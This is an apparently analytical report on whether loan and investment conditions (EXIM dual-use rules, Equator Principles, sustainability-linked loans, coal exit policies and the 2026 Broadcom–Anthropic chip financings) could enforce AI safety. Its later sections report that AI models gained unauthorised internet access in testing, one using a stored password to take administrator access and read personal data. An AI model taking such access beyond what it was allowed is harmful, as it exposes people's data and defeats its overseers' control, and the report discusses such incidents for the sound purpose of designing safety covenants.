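In January 2025, EXIM received the last repayment on the two remaining Mexican satellites. According to GAO's *Export-Import Bank* (2025), this ended Mexico's duty to report on them. One reached orbit in December 2012, and the other was scheduled, as of 2014, to launch by March 2016. Communications satellites commonly last about 15 years, so both are probably still working, and Mexico could now give the military most of their capacity without telling EXIM.

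A year later, GAO's *Export-Import Bank* (2026) found that EXIM was not monitoring any dual-use exports because buyers had fully repaid their loans. EXIM has approved no new dual-use deal since fiscal year 2012, and as of August, no application had reached its board in fiscal year 2026. GAO did not verify buyers' reports to EXIM on how they used the products, so it is hard to tell how well the reporting worked.

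The lender loses much of its power over the buyer well before the last payment. If a buyer repays $100 million in ten equal yearly instalments, a lender that declares a default after one year can demand $90 million at once. After nine years it can demand only $10 million, which a government might willingly pay to stop having to report. A buyer can also end the conditions early by refinancing with another lender, if the contract allows it.

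AI chips may go out of date before the buyer has paid for them. Suppose a data centre has a ten-year loan and replaces its chips after five years. If the contract requires reporting on "the financed equipment", the requirement would cover the discarded chips but not their replacements for the rest of the loan. A condition covering the whole data centre, including replacement chips, would avoid this.

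A condition that outlasts the loan needs a penalty that doesn't depend on the debt. EXIM's 1997 guidance allowed it to suspend a buyer from future financing if the buyer had misrepresented its intentions, which would matter to a government that expected to borrow again. The supplier could also promise EXIM to withhold updates and support from a buyer that breaks the terms. That would work fairly well if the developer hosts the model on its own servers, but badly if the buyer already has the weights.

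Export controls already work independently of the loan. American restrictions on reselling controlled chips to third countries still apply after the buyer has paid for them. A government that wanted lasting limits on surveillance or military use could put them in the export licence and leave EXIM to check only what affects repayment. But licences cover only controlled items, and many AI applications aren't controlled.

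### The OECD Common Approaches

Export credit agencies also follow the Common Approaches, an international standard for reviewing the environmental and social effects of what they finance. The standard is a legally nonbinding recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States. The 2016 version applies to export credits for capital goods and services, except military equipment and agricultural commodities. It covers only credits repaid over two years or more, so it would not apply to a one-year cloud subscription.

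Agencies screen all applications within this scope. They then classify projects in which their share is at least 10 million special drawing rights (an accounting unit of the International Monetary Fund), or very roughly $14 million. They also classify smaller projects in or near sensitive areas and, since 2016, those with a high likelihood of severe human rights impacts.

Category A is for projects, such as large dams, that could do significant, wide-ranging or irreversible damage. They need a full impact assessment, which the public should be able to see at least 30 days before the agency makes its final commitment. Category B projects have milder, mostly local effects, and Category C projects have little or no effect. The usual benchmark is the IFC's performance standards, which cover topics such as working conditions, pollution, land and the rights of Indigenous peoples.

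A data centre would probably be in Category B for its use of water and electricity, or in Category A if it came with a large power station. The buildings and cables are the same whatever the computers are used for, so most of the review would not cover the use of the AI system. The human rights screen is the part most likely to cover it. An agency could reasonably treat the surveillance of protesters as a severe impact of a government data centre, but the IFC's standards give little guidance on how to assess it.

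Agencies are also supposed to require regular reports on Category A projects for as long as they are involved. Their involvement normally ends when the buyer has repaid, so this requirement has the same weakness as EXIM's dual-use rule.

Other governments' lenders attach conditions of a different kind. Under its trade deal with Washington, Japan is financing three huge gas-fired power plants that should supply American AI data centres. Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US* reports that Japan's state bank has approved billions of dollars in loans for these and other projects, and that a state credit agency will insure private loans. Japan gets a lower tariff in return for committing up to $550 billion, and the US president must personally approve each project. The deal shows that governments can attach strong conditions to AI infrastructure, in this case to control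 where the money goes.

### The December deadline

EXIM's authority to operate expires on 31 December 2026, and so does its mandate from Congress to increase financing for exports in fields such as AI. On 1 December, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* that Congress has to decide whether to extend EXIM's remit or close the bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* notes that lawmakers could also change EXIM's risk management rules or limit programmes that the administration has created.

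ExportAI is one of those programmes, so the renewal is a chance to add the conditions it lacks. Congress could require annual end-use reports on AI systems sold to foreign governments, including their police, for as long as the systems are in use. This would cause little delay, and EXIM's engineers already have a procedure, currently unused, for chasing late reports.

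## Environmental lending and the evidence on whether conditions work

Environmental lending has a longer and better-studied record than EXIM's three dual-use deals. Banks have attached environmental conditions to loans for dams, mines and pipelines under common rules since 2003, and economists have measured what happens when investors reward clean companies or refuse to invest in dirty ones. This research is probably the best evidence on whether conditional financing changes what companies do, though none of it is about AI.

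### The Equator Principles

The Equator Principles are voluntary rules for banks that finance large projects. The fourth and current version, Equator Principles (2019), took effect in October 2020. Around that time, 105 institutions in 38 countries had adopted the rules, according to the National Law Review's *EP4 What's New and What's Next Enhanced Equator Principles*.

A bank first grades a project A, B or C by how much harm it could do, much as export credit agencies do under the Common Approaches. For A projects and some B projects, an independent consultant reviews the borrower's environmental and social assessment. If the borrower's plans fall short of the required standards, the bank and borrower agree on an action plan that outlines the gaps and the commitments to close them, as Open Risk Manual's *Equator Principle 4* describes. The loan contract must include compliance covenants,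 and independent monitoring continues after closing, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Revised Equator Principles may make projects more costly to finance*.

Suppose a company wants to borrow $400 million for a dam that would displace 600 households. The bank classifies the project as Category A. The consultant finds that the company has budgeted for new houses but not for the farmland people will lose. The action plan requires the company to provide replacement land before it fills the reservoir, and the loan contract makes this a covenant. A consultant visits the site during construction and reports to the lenders.

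If the company starts filling the reservoir early, it is in breach, but the bank does not have to demand its money back. Under the Principles, the bank first works with the company to fix the problem, and may declare an event of default if the company still hasn't complied after an agreed grace period. The bank therefore has most of its power before it pays out, when it can still refuse to fund a project that falls short.

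No regulator enforces the Principles. The banks undertake an independent review of how they carry them out, according to the Equator Principles website.

Nobody seems to have shown that projects under the Principles do less harm than similar projects without them. Such a study would be difficult because so many large banks have signed that projects financed without the Principles probably differ from the rest in country, size and risk, and because nobody collects comparable figures on the damage each project does. The Principles are therefore better evidence that competing banks can agree on a procedure than that the procedure reduces harm.

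Much of the procedure would suit AI, especially the outside review before signing and the dated list of gaps. But a lender to an AI developer would have to repeat the review for each major model, whereas a dam does much the same thing for fifty years after the consultant approves it.

### Loans whose interest rate depends on a target

A sustainability-linked loan ties the interest rate to a target, such as a cut in emissions. The rate falls slightly if the borrower meets the target and often rises if it doesn't. The borrower can usually spend the money on anything, and missing the target is not normally a default.

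Bankers measure these changes in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. In *Wall Street's ESG Loans Charge Corporate America Little for Missed Goals*, Bloomberg examined 77 loans and found that about 40% of the borrowers had agreed to a penalty and a discount of five basis points each. In Europe, adjustments on loans to heavily indebted companies levelled off in 2022 at between 7.5 and 10 basis points either way, according to Reorg (2023), a credit news service.

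A penalty of five basis points on a $1 billion loan comes to $500,000 a year. At an interest rate of 6%, the company already pays $60 million a year, so missing the target raises its interest bill by less than 1%. Many of these loans are revolving credit facilities, which work like an overdraft, so a company that has drawn nothing pays almost no penalty.

Lenders also have a conflict of interest, because they earn more when the borrower fails to meet the loan's conditions. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that this is awkward for lenders' reputations.

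Easy targets are a further problem. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator, reviewed the market for sustainability-linked loans in 2023 and found weak incentives and unambitious targets. Some banks paid staff for promoting the loans, which may have led them to accept weak terms, according to ESG Today's *FCA Says Sustainability-Linked Loan Market Has Become More Mature, Credible*. In a later letter, the FCA (2025) noted important improvements but still had "concerns about incentives". The interest rate changes tied to the targets were still minimal, according to Global Trade Review's *FCA hails ‘maturing’ market for sustainability-linked loans*.

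Academic studies give little reason to think these loans change companies. Du, Harford and Shin (2023), in *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?*, found no improvement in borrowers' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance after they took out such a loan, and no reduction in the interest margin they paid. The lenders benefited by attracting more deposits afterwards.

*ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared ESG loans by how much the borrower disclosed about the targets. Borrowers tended to have good ESG records already, whether they disclosed much or little. Those that disclosed the details kept their records up, while the records of those that disclosed little got significantly worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that the more open borrowers used the loans to certify what they were already doing and the others used them for greenwashing. Financiers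 of AI developers could at least require that targets be published, so that outsiders can see whether they are easy to meet.

A small change in the interest rate would do even less to make an AI developer delay a release. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion and must pay five basis points more for a year if it releases a model before finishing its safety tests. The penalty is $5 million. If waiting four weeks to finish the tests would cost $400 million in profit, the developer will release early. The penalty would have to be 400 basis points, eighty times the usual one, to make waiting worthwhile.

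### Selling the shares

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) argues that refusing to invest at all has almost no effect for traded shares, even though it looks like a stronger sanction than setting conditions.

Selling a polluter's shares takes no cash out of the company. The buyer probably cares less about pollution than the seller did, and so is unlikely to press the company harder to behave better. The sale could still affect the company if the share price had to fall to attract a buyer. The company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors on new money, would then rise, and it might drop some projects.

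Berk and van Binsbergen estimate this second effect with a model in which some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares and everyone else holds more of them:

*ΔR* ≈ *MRP* × *V* × *γ* / (1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *ΔR* is the rise in the cost of capital of dirty companies relative to clean ones. *MRP* is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors expect from stocks over safe assets, taken to be 6%. *V* is the dirty companies' fraction of the stock market, *γ* is the fraction of investors' wealth that belongs to those who refuse to hold dirty stocks, and *ρ* is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean stocks.

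The correlation between dirty and clean shares determines how much risk the remaining investors take on. If the two rise and fall together, swapping one for the other barely changes an investor's risk, so a tiny discount is enough to persuade them to hold more dirty shares. The table gives their three calculations, and the last row applies the same formula to a boycott by 80% of investors.

| Wealth that refuses (*γ*) | Dirty share of market (*V*) | Correlation (*ρ*) | Rise in cost of capital |
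|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |
| 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| 80% | 27% | 0.93 | about 88 basis points |

They consider the first row the most realistic. They think socially conscious investors would need more than 80% of the market for a boycott to have a significant effect.

They also tested the prediction against share prices from 2002 to 2021, using companies that joined or left an American index of socially responsible shares. Joining raised a company's share price by about 0.24%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Economists still disagree about whether boycotts move prices, so the exact figures are less certain than the general conclusion that a small boycott of traded shares has a small effect.

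The same formula gives a rough estimate of how a boycott would affect AI developers. If the developers made up 20% of the market, their shares had a correlation of 0.8 with the rest of it, and investors with 10% of all wealth refused to hold those shares, the developers' cost of capital would rise by about five basis points. If only Norway's fund refused, with its stake of about 1.5%, the rise would be less than one basis point. The formula does not apply to a private developer, whose shares only a limited group of investors can buy.

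Berk and van Binsbergen think refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little, because other investors will step in. They recommend keeping shares and voting them, or paying directly for useful projects that would lose money and so would not otherwise happen. An AI investor could, for example, fund an independent testing laboratory.

### When dirty companies have to pay more

If a boycott did raise the cost of capital, it could still backfire. In their theory of why, Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, start from the value of a project whose income grows steadily:

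*PV* = *C* / (*r* − *g*)

*PV* is the project's value today, *C* is next year's cash flow, *r* is the cost of capital and *g* is the growth rate. Suppose a cement company can keep an old kiln that earns a steady $10 million a year, or switch to a cleaner one that earns $5 million next year and 5% more each year after that. At a 10% cost of capital, both are worth $100 million. At 12%, the old kiln is worth $83 million and the clean one $71 million. The company keeps the old kiln, because a higher cost of capital reduces the value of later income more than that of earlier income.

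Hartzmark and Shue sorted companies into five groups by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue, using data from 2002 to 2020. In the 2024 version of the paper, a rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital led the dirtiest fifth to emit 6.2 more tons per million dollars of revenue. The cleanest fifth hardly responded. Dirty companies that fell into financial distress increased their emissions by about 40 to 75 tons.

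A company's cost of capital can rise because its business is doing badly, which might itself increase pollution. The pattern still held in a test for this that used changes in investors' demand for dividends, which move the share prices of high-dividend companies for reasons unrelated to how they run their factories.

An increase of 6.2 tons is small for a dirty company. It exceeds the average clean company's emissions of 5 tons, but the average dirty company emits 261 times as much, or about 1,300 tons. A higher cost of capital therefore raised the average dirty company's emissions by roughly 0.5%, and distress raised them by 3% to 6%. If a share boycott adds only 0.44 basis points to the cost of capital, as in the calculation above, the extra pollution is about 0.03 tons.

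Hartzmark and Shue also studied all financing shocks, not only those caused by environmental investors, and they accept that sustainable investing need not be harmful overall. A high enough cost of capital would shrink a dirty company and reduce its total emissions, even if it polluted more for each dollar it earned.

Safety testing, like the cleaner kiln, costs money now and pays off later, if at all, so a developer that is short of cash might cut it early. Nobody seems to have studied whether this happens, but the possibility is a good reason to withhold a payment until the tests are done instead of raising the cost of all the developer's financing.

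Investors also mostly rewarded large percentage cuts in emissions by companies that were already clean, rather than improvements by dirty ones. In 2021 the insurer Travelers emitted about one ton per million dollars of revenue, while Martin Marietta, which makes building materials, emitted about 1,000. Eliminating Travelers' emissions entirely would have saved only as much per dollar of revenue as a 0.1% cut at Martin Marietta. A fund that scores AI companies on safety could make the same mistake by favouring a firm that sells harmless office software over a frontier developer whose smaller improvement matters far more.

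### Banks' exit from coal

The best evidence that refusing finance can work comes from loans. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) matches 82 banks that adopted policies against financing coal between 2014 and 2021 with 7,023 loans and 12,886 bonds that 486 coal companies had raised since 2005.

They first listed possible coal deals and scored each policy from 0 to 1 by the share it ruled out. The Japanese bank MUFG refused only new coal power plants and mountaintop mining, and scored 0.14. Barclays scored 0.93. It refused new and expanded projects and set a schedule for cutting off whole companies, starting in 2020 with those that earned more than half their revenue from coal. The limit fell to 30% of revenue in 2025 and will fall to 10% in 2030.

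They then calculated each coal company's exposure from the banks it had used between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed:

*exposure* = sum over all its banks of (*bank's share of the company's past financing* × *strength of the bank's policy*)

A company that had raised half its money through MUFG and half through Barclays would have an exposure of 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.93, or about 0.54, once both policies were at full strength. The calculation uses past banking relationships, so borrowing less later does not change a company's score. Green and Vallee also compared companies of similar size in the same country and year, so a national fall in demand for coal should not explain the results.

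Companies whose exposure to banks' coal policies was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between companies) raised about 20% less debt a year. They did not make up the shortfall by issuing shares, and there was no detectable switch to banks without coal policies. After 2015, a power plant whose owner had one standard deviation of exposure was 41% more likely to close in a given year than one whose owner had none. Before 2015, exposure did not predict closures, which supports the view that the policies caused the later ones.

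*Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* has weaknesses. Five banks account for 88% of the weight in its main estimate, so the result depends heavily on what those banks' clients did. The fall in borrowing was concentrated among mining companies and was not statistically significant for power companies, even though the facilities that closed were power plants. Green and Vallee suggest that power companies could still borrow to move into other kinds of energy. Their estimate of avoided emissions fell from one gigaton in the 2024 version to 0.62 gigatons in the published version.

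Other lending restrictions have failed. Green and Vallee describe research by Haushalter and colleagues, who found that banks with earlier policies against mountaintop mining did not reduce lending to the companies concerned. Sachdeva and colleagues studied Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that pressed some banks to drop controversial clients, and found that the clients fully replaced the lost loans because most banks were not part of the campaign. By contrast, the banks that adopted coal policies had previously provided 60% of the industry's debt.

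Coal may still be a special case. In *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the legal scholar Alperen Gözlügöl argues that borrowers usually find new lenders, and that studies of coal may miss this because the industry's prospects looked poor to every lender. When Australian banks stopped financing coal, companies turned to Japanese and Chinese lenders. But this did not fully solve the problem for Whitehaven Coal, an Australian producer that Green and Vallee quote. Its finance chief said in 2020 that its banks supported it well, but in 2023 that outside funding was increasingly hard to attract.

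Both accounts could be right. Green and Vallee's comparisons address the concern that falling demand caused the drop in borrowing, but they cannot show that lenders would have stayed away from an industry with better prospects. World coal production was still growing, though, so the industry was not simply in decline.

### Where frontier AI fits

Withholding money seems to work when the company depends on outside finance, especially debt, and cannot easily replace its lenders. Lenders with a large share of the market have to act together, and their rules must identify the target clearly. Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions.

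AI developers' need for outside money is the most promising basis for lending conditions. Independent developers and their suppliers increasingly borrow to pay for computing, and because chips age quickly, they have to return to lenders more often than the owner of a power plant does. Lenders have much less influence over Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which can pay for a great deal from their profits.

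Replacing a lender looks much easier in AI than in coal. Gözlügöl expects refusals to lend to fail where demand remains strong, as it clearly does for AI. When a bank leaves a whole industry, other lenders have no reason to suspect a problem with any one borrower. Lenders can value oil and gas reserves fairly easily, so companies can offer them as collateral, and the same is true of chips, at least while they are new. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and face lighter rules, already seek business that banks have given up.

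There also seems to be no group of AI lenders with a common safety policy, let alone one that provides 60% of the debt. The coal banks already had a shared goal from the 2015 Paris climate agreement and had faced years of pressure from campaigners. Even that cooperation was fragile. Political pressure in the United States has since led major banks to leave climate alliances and drop some fossil fuel pledges.

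A rule defining which frontier developers are unsafe is much harder to write than a list of those developers, because there are few of them. Banks restricting coal lending could use a company's coal revenue, which appears in or near its accounts. Most of those banks also wanted less coal, while a safety-minded lender usually wants the developer to keep operating and behave better. The more useful model is the 30% of coal policies that considered whether a company had a plan to move away from carbon. Barclays's schedule is also worth copying, because borrowers knew years in advance when the rule would tighten.

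A condition can work even when refusing to lend would not, as long as meeting it costs the borrower less than changing lenders. Suppose replacing the $10 billion loan in the earlier example would cost the developer 0.5% in fees and delays, or $50 million. The developer would probably accept outside tests that cost $10 million, but it would not accept the four-week delay that costs $400 million unless most other lenders also required it.

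## Loans for AI chips and data centres

A coal company usually borrows in its own name, so a bank can set conditions directly on the company that mines the coal. A frontier developer often gets its chips through a separate company that exists only to own them. Lenders contract with that company, which trains no models and has no safety policy. Broadcom, an American chip designer, arranged two such financings for Anthropic in 2026, and their terms make it fairly clear which lenders would lose money if Anthropic failed.

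### How a chip loan works

*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the fullest account of the first deal, from June. The deal works in five steps.

1. Anthropic promises to lease more than one gigawatt's worth of TPUs, AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom, for five years. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)
2. A special-purpose vehicle, meaning a company created for one transaction, borrows against that promise. Investors have committed $34.5 billion to it.
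3. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as racks of chips arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. The vehicle buys the racks, and should have drawn about $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic pays rent, which the vehicle uses to pay interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom makes up what the best-protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

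The debt has three parts, or tranches. If the money runs short, the vehicle repays the senior lenders before the junior ones, who charge more for the risk.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than the B lenders do because Broadcom supports their tranche and the vehicle repays it first. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth. On $24 billion, the gap comes to $660 million a year.

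Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks then sold for $12 billion. The senior lenders would recover their full $30 billion, with $12 billion from the sale and $18 billion from Broadcom. The junior lenders would lose all $4.5 billion. Even if the racks were worthless, the senior lenders would lose only $1 billion.

Separate loans pay for the buildings. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for the cloud company Fluidstack, which rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's first lease lasts ten years. The debt there carries 7.75% interest despite Google's support, perhaps because construction could run late. Both guarantors, Google and Broadcom, earn more when developers use more TPUs.

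### Two deals, four months apart

The $35 billion sought in June and the $60 billion reported in October were separate deals. In August, after the June money had been committed, Broadcom was seeking up to $100 billion more, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Reportedly Lines Up $60B AI Chip Financing As Anthropic Expands Compute*, the new package was about $60 billion by early October, $42 billion of it senior debt and $18 billion junior.

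On 26 October Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced the final figure of $63 billion, which they would lend through a newly formed vehicle, with deliveries starting in 2027. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, describes the $35 billion financing as a prior agreement. *Anthropic* (2026), in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, calls the October deal North Star and the earlier one Big Sky.

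| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt | $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt | $4.5 billion | The remaining $19.5 billion or so |
| Broadcom's support | Up to $29 billion | Equal to the senior debt |
| Junior yield | 8.5% | Above 10%, as reported before signing |
| Main lenders | Funds managed by Apollo, with Blackstone and banks | Three banks for the senior debt, Blackstone for much of the junior |
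| Deliveries | From mid-2026 | From 2027 |

The two deals total $97.5 billion of debt, and Broadcom backs roughly $72.5 billion of it. In October it did so through a promise about the chips' "residual value", which in effect guarantees the senior loans. The figure for the junior debt's yield comes from Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, which also reports that companies with similar credit typically pay about 7% in public bond markets.

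Broadcom has also agreed to lend up to $42 billion directly to Anthropic. This loan is separate from the senior part of the October package, which early reports also put at $42 billion. According to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, the direct loan could pay for about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion chip lease, and Broadcom could convert it into Anthropic shares. Anthropic didn't expect to use the loan before listing on the stock market.

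### What lenders asked for

In June some of the junior lenders wanted to see Anthropic's accounts. Their notes had no support from Broadcom, so repayment depended on Anthropic's rent and the value of the chips. Semafor reported that Anthropic resisted sharing financial information, although lenders normally get it, and that some of those approached turned the deal down as a result. The deal still went ahead. If junior lenders with billions at stake couldn't see detailed accounts, they would have had little chance of getting unpublished safety test results.

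Lenders also test cash flow, usually by comparing a borrower's income with its debt payments. A vehicle that repays $35 billion in equal yearly payments over five years at 6% interest would owe about $8.3 billion a year. If its lender wants income to be at least 1.2 times the payments, Anthropic would have to promise about $10 billion a year in rent. Singapore's OCBC is tightening its risk assessments and structuring its loans to make sure that borrowers have enough cash to repay, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng.

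A lender that depends on rent also wants a lease that is hard to cancel. Under SpaceX's agreement to supply Anthropic with computing, as first disclosed, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Anthropic could therefore have left after paying about $3.75 billion, which makes the contract poor security for a five-year loan. Most of Anthropic's commitments are much firmer. It reportedly owes about 80% of the $518 billion it had committed to computing over a decade, whether it uses the capacity or not (Observer, *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market*, 2026).

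By October the banks had more bargaining power. Interest rates were rising, and some banks considered leaving the North Star deal. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, phoned them over a weekend and promised higher rates and wider guarantees, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic*. The banks used their power to get these terms, and there is no sign that they asked for anything on safety.

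Lending became harder still in November. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, citing Bloomberg and The Information, reported that Société Générale and two large Japanese banks, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, had become more cautious about data centres. Banks were finding it difficult to pass the risk on to insurers and other investors. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had fallen so far in price in October that some yielded about 15%. Its competitor Nebius had failed to issue high-yield bonds in September and instead took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup.

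Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. That may still be right, since $63 billion was raised two months later, but financing has become more expensive. Lenders who can refuse a deal are better able to add conditions.

No AI loan seems to have a publicly disclosed safety covenant. Apollo (2026), which led the June deal, mentions no safety condition in its announcement, and neither do the four lenders in the October deal. The contracts are private, so they could contain unannounced terms. Ordinary clauses may also matter for safety, such as a borrower's promise to obey the law or to report events that could seriously damage its business.

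### Who has a reason to ask about conduct

A guarantee from Broadcom shifts the senior lenders' attention to whether Broadcom can pay, how much it has promised and when it has to pay. If reckless conduct raised Anthropic's chance of failing by one percentage point a year, and the chips would be worthless if it failed, the junior lenders' expected loss in the June deal would rise by about $45 million a year. The senior lenders' expected loss would rise by about $10 million a year, although they have lent almost seven times as much. If the chips kept even a small part of their value, the senior lenders would lose nothing.

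The guarantee moves most of that risk to Broadcom, which could in principle supervise the developer better than a bank could, because it knows the hardware, has long-term contracts with Anthropic and would have to pay for a failure. But Broadcom also wants to sell chips. It expects more than $100 billion of revenue from AI chips next year, and Anthropic will account for over 40% of that, according to SiliconANGLE. Broadcom will therefore probably tolerate a lot from Anthropic before it asks for a delay.

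Junior lenders are the most natural group to ask for a safety covenant, because they have money at risk and don't sell chips. The October deal has about four times as much junior debt as the June one, and Blackstone was due to provide about half of it. One large lender can negotiate a special term much more easily than many small ones can. In June the lenders passed roughly half of the $35 billion on to other investors, according to Communications Today. A lender that plans to sell its share has less reason to care what the developer does in later years.

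Broadcom's capacity to give guarantees is also limited. Khaleej Times reported that Moody's, a credit rating agency, considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would rise if it made several such deals in a short period. Broadcom wants its financing platform to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, and the June deal covered a little over one gigawatt. If Broadcom can't guarantee all of that, lenders will have to judge the developers themselves.

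### What a pause costs

A developer that rents chips owes the rent even when it isn't using them, which could discourage it from pausing training for safety reasons. Tech Times argues more broadly that as chipmakers, utilities, data-centre operators and credit funds come to depend on AI growth, more institutions lose money from a slowdown, so governments and companies will find it harder to agree on one.

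Two developers nevertheless paused some work this autumn. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run (pretraining) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The purpose was to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend.

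Anthropic had already disclosed in its October stock-market filing that it delayed pretraining by more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*). The two delays may overlap. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

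Heavy financial commitments didn't prevent delays of a few weeks. One reason is that a developer can use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. Anthropic says its growth is limited by the supply of computing, not by demand, according to Observer, so chips freed by a delayed training run can probably earn money the same day. The developer loses revenue later if the delay makes its next model reach customers late.

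Taking a model off the market is much more expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a model that brought in half of that went off sale for six weeks, and customers didn't switch to another Claude model, the company would lose about $3.9 billion in revenue while its rent stayed the same. Anthropic says its revenue depends largely on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could increase the risk of default (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Business Standard reported that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due at once and limit its use of Broadcom's $42 billion loan to cover them. Debt is therefore most likely to distort the most important decision in an emergency, whether to withdraw a dangerous model that customers are already using.

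Anthropic can still afford a short pause. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Six weeks of rent on the chips in the June deal would be well under 1% of that. A developer that had borrowed as much but lacked the cash would find the same pause far harder, and it's the one a lender should worry about. Anthropic's cash is also small next to the roughly $895 billion it had promised to spend as of September, including leases, according to Financial Express.

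Lenders could make safety pauses cheaper by letting a developer defer rent during a pause and add the missed weeks to the end of the lease. If rent were $7 billion a year, a six-week deferral would postpone about $0.8 billion. At 6% interest, that would cost about $48 million for each year the payment was delayed, which the developer could pay. The lenders would need an outside body to confirm the safety reason, because a developer running out of money would be tempted to invent one.

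### Why lenders might care anyway

Lenders also have reason to be more cautious than shareholders about the early release of a risky model, at least if their loans aren't guaranteed. If the release succeeds, shareholders may gain a great deal, while lenders receive the same interest as before. If it causes a disaster that bankrupts the developer, both lose money.

Insurance can't fully remove this risk. A lender can require the vehicle to insure its chips against fire, but Anthropic says in its filing that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A regulator's order could also threaten repayment. Amodei has argued that governments should be able to block models they consider too dangerous, as Tech Times reported in June. If they get and use that power,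 the developer will lose revenue from the model and still owe rent.

But lenders, like other investors, care only about harm that affects them, and damage to strangers may never affect the rent. They also have no financial reason to charge more for the risk that AI kills everyone, since, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. A lender's interest overlaps with the public's for incidents between these extremes, which are serious enough to ruin one developer but not everyone.

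### A safety covenant on a $35 billion loan

The following covenant is invented, but it uses the structure of the June deal. Since the borrower is a vehicle that only owns chips, the developer's promises would have to be in the lease or in a separate agreement with the lenders.

| The developer promises to | Evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its published safety framework in force as it stood on the day of signing, unless the lenders agree to a change that weakens it | The published text | Interest on the loan rises by 0.25 points, at the developer's expense, until it restores the text |
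| Report any serious incident to the lenders within 15 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it | A notice signed by a senior executive | The same rise until it reports |
| Have in place every safeguard that the framework requires for models in use | An outside assessor's certificate before each payout | No new payout while a safeguard is missing |

The contract has to define a "serious incident", which could include theft of model weights, a model's unauthorised access to outside computers, and deaths or serious injuries that a model helped to cause. The testing failures in Anthropic's filing would have counted as unauthorised access. A testing partner had mistakenly left the internet connected, and four models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them found a stored password, gained administrator access to somebody else's system and read personal data, according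 to Hindustan Times. These terms would have required Anthropic to report the incident, but the partner's mistake would not have put Anthropic in breach. The covenant is designed this way because a developer that is punished for every incident will look for fewer of them.

The phrase "or should have known" comes from the US rule on investment in Chinese AI. Without that phrase, the 15 days would never start for a developer that didn't check its logs.

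A rise of 0.25 percentage points costs $87.5 million a year if the whole $35 billion is outstanding, or $60 million a year if the lenders have paid out only $24 billion.

Dividing $35 billion by five years gives a lease of $7 billion a year, so a six-week pause with the chips completely idle would cost 7 × 6/52, or about $0.8 billion. That is about nine times the extra interest for a whole year. (The pause would really cost nearer $1 billion, because the rent also has to cover the interest.) The rate would have to rise by about 2.3 points for a year to match the cost of the pause. As with rate-linked environmental loans, the developer would pay the extra interest rather than pause.

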